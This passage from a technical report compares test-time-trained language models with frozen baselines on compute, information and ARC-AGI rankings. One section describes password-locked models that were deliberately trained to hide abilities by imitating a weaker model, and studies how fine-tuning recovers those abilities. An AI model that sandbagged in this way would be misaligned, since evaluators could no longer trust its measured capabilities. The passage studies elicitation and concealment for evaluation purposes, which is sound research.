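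With $\Delta = 5$ and 100 such distractors, the limit is about 60%, but with 10,000 it is 1.5%. More reasoning with the same weights is subject to the same limit, unless some step happens to find the right passage. Weight updates, however, can change the match scores themselves. The measurements fit this account. On the longest transaction logs, the relevant tokens received 4% of the attention in the frozen model and 25% in the adapted one. The formal proof is less conclusive because it assumes training that directly rewards attention to the relevant token, whereas the actual method trains the model to predict random stretches of the text, with no information about which part matters.

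Wu and colleagues report a larger gain at matched compute with TTT-Consolidate, which trains a model on several attempts at a problem. Qwen3-1.7B was given eight attempts at each problem from ten mathematics and science benchmarks, and at most three of the eight were correct. The adapted model averaged 35.4% using a total of about 1.05 × 10¹⁵ operations per problem. The best frozen-model baseline at that budget used a separate scoring model to choose among ten attempts and scored 29.1%. A majority vote over 18 attempts used 1.5 times the compute and scored 22.6%.

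These test conditions put voting at a disadvantage, though. The team sampled 40 attempts per problem from five models and chose groups in which most attempts were wrong. Voting on an ordinary set of attempts would presumably do better when most of them are right. The results therefore show how well each method recovers from bad attempts, which is a narrower question than how best to use 10¹⁵ operations on a problem.

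A simpler control is the frozen model working on its own. With up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 28.5% on the same problems. That is below the adapted model's 35.4%, but above the 23.6% that the adapted model scored when all eight attempts were wrong. One response from the frozen model takes roughly a twelfth of the operations in the adapted run, so a vote over twelve of its own unfiltered responses would use about the same compute, and could well score above 28.5%. Wu and colleagues don't report such a vote.

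The updates themselves improve the score. In control runs with only wrong attempts, the prepared model scored 7.5% before the updates and 22.0% after them. Training eight separate adapters, one on each attempt, and taking a vote among their answers gave only 11.7% with similar compute, so it matters that the model learns from all the attempts together. But the method works well only after compute-heavy preparation on other problems, and the team tested it only on models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Larger models might need less help combining attempts.

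### What happens as the budget grows

A method that wins at one budget may stop winning at a larger one. Liu, Mang and colleagues studied this in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) using Elo ratings, as in chess. They treated the best solution at each token budget as a player, compared it with the best solutions from other runs, and fitted ratings to the wins and losses.

Independent sampling has a known slope on this scale. Suppose one run draws $n$ samples and another draws $m$. Each of the $n + m$ samples is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first run wins with probability $n/(n+m)$, and its odds are $n$ to $m$. A rating difference of $\Delta$ corresponds to odds of $10^{\Delta/400}$, which gives

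$$\Delta = 400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m}.$$

Every tenfold increase in samples therefore adds 400 points on any task. A method that gains points faster than this is getting something from its earlier attempts that fresh samples would not provide.

Liu and colleagues ran the TTT-Discover approach five times on a shape-packing puzzle, using the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The rating briefly rose faster than the sampling line. Its slope then fell back towards 400, so by the end of the run further adaptation raised the rating about as much as further sampling would have.

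Their budget includes only generated tokens, not the compute for the updates. If the updates triple the total compute, they shift the curve along the logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Tripling the samples adds $400 \log_{10} 3$, or about 191 points, so the adapted run must lead by more than that at equal tokens to be ahead at equal operations.

This is rather weak evidence about long runs. Each run generated 6.6 million tokens, less than 2% of the roughly 410 million in a full TTT-Discover run, and there was only one task. The sampling line is also theoretical, and the comparison doesn't include a frozen run of the same model.

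In the same work, agents with frozen weights also gained faster than sampling at first, but their slopes later fell below 400. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent Kimi Code 100 million tokens for the packing puzzle, it did best with the budget split into three independent sessions. Three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short ones. A single long agent session would therefore be a weak frozen control for an adapted run, though restarts might help adapted models too.

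Training before the test can produce a full reversal. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with a limit on answer length. This is domain fine-tuning, since the weights stay fixed during the test. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, before and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

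| Tokens allowed per answer | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Trained model | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

Training raised the score by 41 points when the model was tested at 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 22 at 64,000, so a test at 8,000 tokens alone would have missed the loss. With a training limit of 4,000 tokens, the average effect went from a gain of 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens to a loss of 30.2 at 64,000. All 18 of the main training runs, across three model families, showed a crossover from gain to loss as the token budget grew.

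Part of the gain at small budgets comes from finishing answers within the token limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the base model ran out on every AIME answer, usually before giving a result. When Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped it at the limit and made it answer, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points, about a quarter of the gain from training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, forcing an answer added 56.2 points. A frozen control at a tight budget should therefore be prompted for a final answer before it runs out of tokens.

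The loss at large budgets seems to come from giving unfinished answers no reward during training. The model learned to keep its reasoning short, and it rarely used the extra tokens when they became available. Making it continue didn't restore its accuracy. Fine-tuning on artificially shortened answers lowered the score by 38.4 points at 64,000 tokens, but fine-tuning on naturally short answers did no such damage. The loss was much smaller on some other tasks. At 64,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored 2.2 points below the base model on GPQA and 1.0 below it on a coding benchmark. Test-time reinforcement learning also limits the length of attempts, so it could have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

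### Why the results differ

Differences in the frozen model's success rate probably explain most of the disagreement. If each sample has a 50% chance of success, seven samples contain at least one success 99% of the time, so weight updates can add almost nothing. This is close to the situation in Barnes's main set of tasks, where 16 samples were enough. If the chance is one in a million, 25,600 samples contain a success only 2.5% of the time, and tripling the number of samples raises that to 7.4%. If weight updates instead raised the chance per sample to one in ten thousand halfway through a run of 25,600, the run would succeed about 73% of the time. Searching for a record is more like this second case, where a factor of three in compute matters much less than a change in the success rate.

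Updates can raise the success rate only if the early attempts contain something to learn from. With a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 64 attempts contains no success 94% of the time. All the attempts then get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A graded reward such as runtime avoids this, because it can distinguish slow kernels from slightly faster ones before any of them breaks a record. TTT-Consolidate and the query-only method avoid the problem by learning from text instead of rewards.

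The results of sampling depend on how one sample is chosen from the set. Barnes tried several ways of choosing among the frozen model's 64 kernels per task, considering only those that gave correct results. Picking the kernel to which the model assigned the highest probability succeeded in 50% of cases, a random pick in 59%, the least likely kernel in 80%, and the fastest by measurement in 100%. There were only ten cases, so the ranking of the first three is uncertain, but the range is wide enough to reverse a comparison with an adapted model. For kernels and mathematical bounds, a program can check every candidate. For a question about a long document there is usually no such check, so methods that improve a single answer have more room to outperform sampling.

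The experiments used very different sample budgets. Barnes used 320 samples on five tasks, and TTT-Discover used 25,600 on one. The smaller experiment couldn't have detected an advantage that takes thousands of samples to build up, and the larger one doesn't establish that updates are worth the extra compute in a short run. The most useful missing experiment is probably a frozen gpt-oss-120b on the H100 kernel, with 76,800 samples and the same reuse of solutions as TTT-Discover. It would roughly match both the search strategy and the number of operations, and would show how much of the remaining factor of 1.7 is due to the weight updates.

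## What information the adapted model receives

Two runs aren't comparable if one model receives more information than the other, even if both use the same number of operations. An adapted model may have trained on the test's other questions, or on scores for its earlier answers, while the frozen model was given one question at a time. To find out how much of a gain comes from extra information, testers need an information-matched control, which is a frozen run with the same examples, feedback and reference material as the adapted one.

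The information can come from five places. For each of them, there are cases where testers can't build the control.

| Source of information | What the frozen model should get | When testers can't provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | The same demonstrations in its prompt | The adapted model trains on more altered copies than a prompt can hold |
| Unlabelled test inputs | The same questions, without answers | The questions and the model's attempts at them are too long for a prompt |
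| Scores from a grader | The same number of grader calls, with scored attempts available for reuse | Thousands of scored attempts shape the weights, but only a few fit in a prompt |
| Other test tasks | The visible parts of those tasks | There are too many tasks for a prompt |
| Outside data from the same domain | The same reference material, or one round of fine-tuning on it | Testers can't fine-tune the model, or don't know what it has already seen |

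### Demonstrations and altered copies

Demonstrations are the easiest information to match, because a frozen model reads the same ARC pairs that TTT trains on. TTT also trains on altered copies of these pairs, which give the model the programmers' knowledge that an ARC rule usually still holds after the grids are rotated or their colours are swapped. Putting all the copies in a prompt is rarely practical. At one token per cell, three pairs of the largest grids take 5,400 tokens, so 250 such puzzles would take 1.35 million.

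A frozen model can use the same knowledge with less compute by answering several altered versions of a puzzle and combining the answers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* with a model from their BARC system on the 400 public ARC puzzles.

| | Original puzzle only | Several versions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.1% | 35.25% |
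| Adapted | 39.25% | 43.0% |

The full adapted system scores 13.9 points higher than the plain frozen model, but 6.1 of those points can be gained without training. When both models answer several versions, training adds 7.75 points.

The frozen baseline of 39.3% in Akyürek and colleagues' text is also more likely to be a copying error, since 39.25%, which rounds to the same figure, is an adapted score here.

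### Scores from a grader

Best-of-25,600 sampling called the kernel-timing program as often as TTT-Discover did, but it used the timings only to choose the best kernel at the end, while TTT-Discover used them throughout the run. The frozen run that built on its earlier solutions is therefore also a closer control for the information the model receives.

Even this control isn't fully matched. The adapted model had trained on 25,088 scored attempts before its last batch. In the experiments of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the model's context window, which limits how much it can read and write at once, was 32,768 tokens, about enough for two attempts of average length.

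Scores need more care when the grader has an answer key. On a question with four options, three verdicts of "wrong" reveal the correct one. If an adapted run and a frozen run got the same number of grader calls, their scores would be comparable, but neither would apply to users who have no such grader. Kernel timings don't have this problem, because anyone who wants a fast kernel can time one.

### Training on the whole test set

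Li and colleagues used pooled adaptation, with material from all 400 evaluation puzzles. Their program made about 12,000 practice puzzles from the demonstrations, much as Akyürek and colleagues' program did. It then added 10,000 puzzles from two outside collections and trained one adapter on the combined set.

Akyürek and colleagues reached 53.0% by training a separate adapter for each puzzle, starting from BARC's fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues' pooled version had more information but reached 43.0%. The two recipes differed in other ways too, so pooling may not be the cause of the lower score.

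Li and colleagues had solved examples for every puzzle, but test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) needs only the questions. In the original version, from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The program rewards answers that match the label, and a gradient step makes them more likely. The model goes through the benchmark many times (80 for the 30 problems of AIME 2024) and is then tested on the same questions.

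With adaptation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. Voting over more answers from the frozen model probably wouldn't close the gap in mathematics, since single answers from the adapted model were more accurate than a vote over 64 answers from the original. A larger vote is only more likely to select the original model's most common answer.

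At the start of training on AIME 2024, the votes gave the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the wrong answers were scattered, so even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

The 92% overstates how good the rewards are, because when the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is wrong too. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 answers agree on a wrong result, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. Training then makes the wrong result more common, so the next vote is even more likely to pick it.

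More samples fix only some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong because the sample is small from votes that are wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over 5 samples picks the wrong answer 32% of the time, and a vote over 65 samples only about 5%. If the percentages are reversed, a larger vote picks the wrong answer more often.

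How well votes replace true answers depends on the model. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL came close to training on the true answers of MATH-500. Shen and colleagues found a gap of about 1.3 points for a small Qwen model on 370 of those problems. But for Llama-3.1-8B on AMC23, another set of competition problems, training on votes gave 49.5% and training on true answers gave 88.2%. Even with 32 tries per problem, the Llama model trained on votes solved only 50.0%, so it got about half the problems right nearly every time and the other half wrong every time.

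### Why this isn't a leak, and why it still matters

Neither pooled training on ARC demonstrations nor TTRL leaks the answers. Li and colleagues' program never reads the hidden output grids, and TTRL's labels come from the model itself. The adapted weights $\theta'$ therefore depend only on the original weights $\theta_0$, the visible material $X$ and random numbers. If $K$ is the answer key, then

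$$I(K;\, \theta' \mid \theta_0, X) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Someone who already has the original model and the visible material would learn nothing more about the key from the adapted weights.

This assumes that the answer key didn't influence the choice of method. Zuo and colleagues describe failed runs on AIME 2024 with other settings for temperature (how random the sampling is) and batch size. A team that picks its settings by test accuracy lets in some information about the answers. In these failed runs, though, the model's outputs also stayed unusually random, which is a warning sign that a team can see without the key.

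Li and colleagues apply this standard to an older ARC program, marking the comparison as unfair because the program's designer had looked at the evaluation puzzles. They mark Akyürek and colleagues' score of 47.1% as fair, which seems generous because that team had tuned its method on 80 of the same puzzles.

Even without a leak, a pooled score doesn't show how well a model would handle a single new task. Before it answers the first puzzle, the model has practised on the other 399, so it has had a chance to learn the test's typical grid sizes and kinds of rule. A user with only one puzzle couldn't give it that practice. To match the information a model receives under TTRL, a frozen control would need the other questions in its prompt, perhaps with the model's own voted solutions. If each solution ran to 3,072 tokens, the length limit in most of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the prompt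 would need about 92,000 tokens for AIME 2024, which many current models can read, and about 1.5 million for MATH-500.

An easier method is to adapt the model on half of the questions and test it on the other half. If it does equally well on both halves, it has learned something general, and its score is more like one from domain fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues' results are some evidence of this general learning, since training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others.

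### Outside data and second models

Testers can easily give a frozen model the same outside data as the adapted one if they can fine-tune it. The main BARC model had already trained on both of the collections that Li and colleagues added at test time, so the additions probably gave the adapted version little that the frozen one lacked. Another BARC model, the same size but fine-tuned on fewer puzzles, had trained on only one of the collections, so the new data may explain some of its improvement from 19.25% to 29.75%. Outsiders often can't check what data a closed model was trained on. Li and colleagues count a Claude 3.5 entry as a fair comparison, but note that it relied on a closed model.

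Information can also come from a second model. Shen and colleagues train a "rectifier" on labelled questions from outside the target set. During TTRL, it judges whether the most common answer is right and can reject it. Single-answer accuracy on AMC23 was 1.0 point higher than with plain voting when the rectifier was the same size as the adapted model (1.7 billion weights), and 3.3 points higher when it had 4 billion weights. The larger rectifier presumably contributes mathematical knowledge beyond what it learned from the labels. A matched control would let the same rectifier choose among the frozen model's answers.

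### Resets and task order

With a reset after every task, each task starts from the same weights, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter. Without one, the weights after task $t$ are

$$\theta_t = A(\theta_{t-1}, d_t),$$

where $A$ is the adaptation procedure and $d_t$ the material from that task. The first task then gets no help from the others, while the last one benefits from everything before it.

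The average score can hide this. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 20% on the first task to 60% on the 400th. The average is 40%, but it would have been 25% if the test had stopped after 100 tasks. Testers who allow carry-over should report accuracy by position in the sequence and repeat the run with several random orders. The matched control is a frozen model that gets the tasks in the same order and keeps notes or worked examples from earlier ones.

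The order of the questions could matter more when they vary in difficulty. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. A run that starts with easy questions might therefore get better labels early and be better prepared for the hard ones. This is untested for TTRL, since Zuo and colleagues leave learning from a stream of questions to future work.

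### Does adaptation only reveal what the model could already do?

If the frozen model already had the ability being tested, adaptation only makes that ability easier to use, and the adapted score is a better measurement of the same model. If adaptation teaches the model something new, the frozen and adapted scores describe models with different abilities.

Experiments show that a little training can reveal an ability that a model was deliberately trained to hide. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

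- On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.
- Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.
- Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated one so weak that it produced almost no correct answers to reward.

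These locks may be unusually easy to undo, because the team added them by fine-tuning models that already had the ability. In a small test with models that had the lock from the start of training, recovering the ability took two to four times as much data, though still not much. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) continue this work in *The Elicitation Game* with a new way of hiding abilities. They note that people have also found latent abilities in real models, sometimes long after release.

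Other experiments limit how many weights training can change, instead of hiding the ability. The 2025 paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 200 bytes, about as much text as a long sentence. It's hard to see how a new skill could fit in that space, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

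The reverse inference, from quick learning to a hidden ability, needs more support. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model absorbs from its training examples. For $n$ examples, the excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. With losses in bits, the result is in bits too.

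Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits, and both end at 0.2. The first has losses of 2 and 1.1 on its first two examples and 0.2 from then on, so it absorbs 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples and absorbs about 9,000 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but training seems to have revealed an ability the first model already had and taught the second a new one. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to several model families, reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

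The best evidence that the measure tracks prior ability comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. They report that this made training on the target task look like revealing an ability the model already had, and cut the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Several kinds of evidence can help to tell revealing from teaching, but each can mislead.

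| Evidence | Suggests revealing | Suggests teaching | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | A few examples | Thousands of examples | One example can be enough to pick a rule from a short list |
| Frozen samples | Right answers already appear | Right answers almost never appear | With enough samples, nearly any answer appears |
| Subjects left out of training | They improve as well | They improve little | A newly taught skill can carry over too |
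| Bits absorbed per example as the dataset grows | Falls from the start | May rise before it falls | Learning the answer format distorts the early part |

TTRL seems mostly to reveal abilities the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, so difficult mathematics can't have been its main problem. Its answers on the easiest level averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%. Much of that gain probably came from learning to give short, complete answers.

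TTT-Discover is harder to classify. Its best kernel was much faster than any the frozen model found in 25,600 samples, which suggests that training taught the model something new, but the model may have combined techniques it already knew. EDL can't yet resolve this, because Donoway and colleagues define it only for training on examples with known answers, and TTT-Discover and TTRL both use reinforcement learning.

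There may be no sharp line between teaching a model an ability and revealing one it already has. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. A prompt with 50 translated words falls in between. EDL doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it varies with the training method and the order of the examples, and because related training can gradually move a task from teaching towards revealing.

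Whether a frozen model can do a task also depends on how many samples are drawn. A language model gives almost every possible answer some small probability, so with unlimited sampling it could do nearly anything. Someone who can draw and check ten million samples can expect to find a solution that appears once in a million, but someone who can draw only a hundred cannot. So the claim that a frozen model "already had" an ability can be tested only if it includes a prompt, a number of samples and a way of choosing among them.

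## ARC-AGI: ranking test-time-trained entries against frozen models

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC benchmarks, publishes scores for systems that train on the test puzzles and for commercial models whose weights stay fixed. The two groups usually also differ in how much computation and information they use. ARC Prize's labels record some of these differences, but it has no label for weight updates.

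### What the benchmark measures

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) are sets of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) is a set of games. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently, so each puzzle has its own rule and only a few demonstrations.

Anyone can download the training and public evaluation puzzles. The organisers withhold a semi-private set, which they use to test commercial models over the internet, and a private set for their yearly competition. They do this because, according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, "the test taker must not know what the test will be".

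Supporters of per-task training can argue from the definition that it should be allowed. A solver that learns a new rule has to store it somewhere, and neural networks normally store what they learn through gradient descent. Every solver gets the demonstrations, and training on them leaks no answers. Demonstrations in a prompt also change a frozen model's behaviour, so it would be odd to allow that but forbid training on them. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck call ARC a natural setting for test-time training because each task comes with demonstrations.

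They can also point out that outsiders can't check which puzzles a commercial model was trained on, so a high frozen score may partly reflect familiarity with similar puzzles. A small network trained from scratch has been trained only on data its designer chose. This is roughly why Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, uses ARC to study how much a model can learn from few examples, and sets aside language models and methods that need large amounts of synthetic data.

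Critics can cite the same definition, because it includes efficiency. A person looks at three demonstration pairs, while the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in its usual configuration, trains on altered versions of them about 300,000 times. ARC Prize's policy also aims to give no test-taker an advantage in "information, context, strategy, or answers", and a programmer's well-chosen list of alterations is arguably a strategy.

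Another objection to pooled adaptation is that it gives the model a preview of the whole test. The adaptation may also be of little use afterwards, because some of these systems can't attempt a new puzzle without another training run. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe the original expectation as conventional machine learning with whole tasks as the data points, in which a model trains on the training tasks and is then tested on tasks it has never seen.

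The efficiency objection also applies to frozen models, since a large language model needs far more training data than any of the small networks. The objections about seeing the whole test apply only to pooled training. A system that trains on one puzzle, answers it and resets seems well within the aim of the benchmark. Pooled training is harder to defend, although the testing policy has no rule against either method.

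### The winning entries and the frozen models of their time

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the system built by the ARChitects, the prize-winning team in the 2024 competition. The team fine-tuned a language model to write grids as text, then trained it again on each test puzzle's demonstrations. A search produced candidate answers and dropped any that fell below a set probability. The system ranked the rest by the probability the model gave them across rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle. It scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1.

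On 20 December 2024, two weeks after the competition results, ARC Prize announced a much higher score for OpenAI's o3, a commercial reasoning model. On the semi-private set, o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" in its chart because OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles.

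In this report's terms, that is domain fine-tuning, and the model was frozen during the test for both o3 scores. The label was useful, but it made o3 look more unusual than it was, since competition entrants routinely trained on the same puzzles. It also didn't show how much the tuning had helped, which would have required a score for the same model without training on the ARC puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort, but it was a different model and used less compute per puzzle, so the 23-point drop doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

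NVARC, the 2025 winner, followed the ARChitects' design. Its authors, two NVIDIA researchers, trained a model of at most 4 billion weights on 3.26 million augmented puzzle samples, then trained a LoRA adapter on each test puzzle. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts its cost at $0.20 per task. NVIDIA wrote that it had outperformed far larger and more expensive models, which was true of some, but ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system by the company Poetiq, which repeatedly refines a commercial model's answers, at 54%.

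These scores are far below the current ones. In the 2026 results, four teams passed the organisers' grand-prize target of 85% on the private set. Faisal names the winner as Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25%. Frozen commercial models score slightly higher on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, all from November 2026. All three scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

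| Year | Version | Competition winner | A leading commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARChitects, 53.5% | o3 (tuned), 75.7% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 24.03% | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, 91.25% | GPT-6.2, 95.8% |

The commercial model has the higher score in all three years, but this isn't evidence against weight updates. The winners ran offline on a small fixed computer, while the commercial models ran in data centres. The scores also come from different hidden sets. It's also unclear whether the 2026 row compares an adapted system with a frozen one, because neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains whether Chen's system trained on the test puzzles.

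The competition allows a closer comparison because every entry has the same limit of four L4 GPUs for twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or an average of 12 minutes of GPU time per puzzle. Entrants can use that time for gradient steps or longer reasoning. Nguyen and Trinh tried both and reported scores on the 120 semi-private puzzles.

| System | Weights during the run | Score |
|---|---|---|
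| NVARC's released 4-billion-weight model | Trained on each puzzle | 28.96 (mean) |
| The same, fine-tuned on 1,920 more real puzzles, with better scheduling | Trained on each puzzle | 33.06 (mean of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | Fixed | 44.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, cut down to fit the chips | Fixed | 56.67 |

With equal hardware and time, the frozen reasoning models scored 11 and 24 points higher. They are also larger and newer, so the table shows which whole system is better within the limits, not whether weight updates help. Testing whether they help would require training Qwen3.8-27B on each puzzle within the same twelve hours. There is little time for this training because the model can generate only about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two.

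Scores can also change more without training than the table shows. Qwen3.8-27B started at 26.81, below NVARC. Most of its gain came from how Nguyen and Trinh ran it. They capped its reasoning inside the serving software, had it write a program after each answer and checked that program on the demonstrations, and gave every input one long attempt before giving any a second. A tester who stopped at 26.81 would have concluded that per-task training was the better use of the hardware.

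### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on about 1,000 tasks, and credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module works with a fast one. HRM appeared to beat language models thousands of times its size with almost no training data, and posts about the result drew more than 4 million views on X.

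ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden puzzles and analyzed which of its components contributed to its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was 9 points below HRM's public score. Some drop is normal because the public puzzles are somewhat easier, though this one was on the high side. An entry that had overfitted the public set might have fallen to 10% or less, so HRM's ability was real.

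The brain-inspired design, however, contributed little. When the team put an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) with the same number of weights into the same pipeline, it scored within about 5 points of the original without any tuning. An outer loop that feeds the network's answer back to it for correction contributed much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The loop mattered mainly during training. A network trained with 16 passes but tested with a single pass scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with a single pass.

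The finding that matters most for comparisons with frozen models concerns HRM's training data. Its 960 training tasks included 400 from the ARC training set and 160 from a related benchmark, ConceptARC. The other 400 were the public evaluation puzzles themselves, with their demonstrations but without the test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the demonstrations of those 400 puzzles and nothing else, it still scored 31%. (This is a public-set score, and its closeness to the 32% on hidden puzzles is a coincidence.)

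ARC Prize concluded that HRM is "fundamentally a zero-pretraining test-time training approach". In its summary, it also attributed most of the performance to memorising solutions to the evaluation tasks, which is misleading. HRM never saw the test answers, so it couldn't have memorised them. It had to learn each rule from the demonstrations and apply it to a new grid. Later in the same analysis, ARC Prize describes HRM more accurately as using gradient descent to encode a program for each task in its weights.

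HRM's input format makes it even more dependent on this training. A language model gets a puzzle's demonstrations in its prompt, whereas HRM gets only the test grid and an identification number for the puzzle. HRM learns which rule goes with each number during training, so it has no information about the rule for a number it hasn't trained on. It therefore has no frozen score on a new puzzle, and researchers can't run the usual control, which is the same system with the updates switched off.

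The hidden-set score of 32% is an adapted score for the same reason. ARC Prize had to train HRM on the semi-private demonstrations before it could answer any puzzles, which is partly why the run took more than nine hours and cost $148.50. Keeping a test set secret prevents a developer from training on the answers or choosing settings to suit the puzzles, but a program can still train on the demonstrations once the run begins.

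Even the 31% partly reflects training on other puzzles, because HRM trained on all 400 at once. ARC Prize didn't have time to train a separate HRM on each one, but guessed that the result would be close to the 21% of CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu that trains a new network on every puzzle. If the guess is right, a puzzle's own demonstrations account for about 21 of HRM's 41 points, the other evaluation puzzles for another 10, and the 560 remaining tasks for the last 10. The right comparison for HRM would then be with other systems that train on the test's pooled demonstrations, not with a language model that is given one puzzle at a time.

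### The Tiny Recursive Model

TRM, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in October 2025, simplifies HRM and has only 7 million weights. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The same question arises because TRM's original training also includes the demonstrations of the test puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck call this setup transductive, meaning that training can already adapt the model to the tasks it will face. They contrast it with an inductive setup, in which the model first sees each test task when it has to solve it.

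Some experiments with TRM come close to the one that ARC Prize couldn't run on HRM. TRM was made inductive by training it on one test puzzle at a time and resetting it after each one.

| How TRM trained | Score on the 400 public puzzles |
|---|---|
| From scratch on one test puzzle at a time | 19.6% |
| On ARC's training puzzles, then on one test puzzle at a time | 37.5% |
| On training, ConceptARC and test demonstrations together (the original method) | 44.6% |

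The 19.6% is close to the 21% that ARC Prize had guessed for HRM, which supports the guess, though TRM is a different network. This kind of training can exceed 21%, since VARC, a network that treats grids as images, reached 35.5% when trained from scratch on one puzzle at a time. The last step in the table, from 37.5% to 44.6%, doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the original method also used ConceptARC and divided its training differently.

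Work on these small networks now mostly compares models trained in similar ways. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for STRM, a new version of TRM trained on the same data splits and augmentations and for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). It lists 53.8% for a rival, URM, but notes that URM has twice as many blocks and trained for twice as many epochs. URM's score is also based on one attempt per puzzle, while STRM's is based on two. Vakde's network scores 44% and is also trained from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles together, which takes an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The accompanying chart includes only models with similar test-time training, which is the right comparison, although the introduction also says that the network beats many language models.

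### Two networks with equal training budgets

Even among adapted systems, the published scores don't say which network is better, because each team chose its own training budget. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measure the budget as

$$B = D \times V \times P,$$

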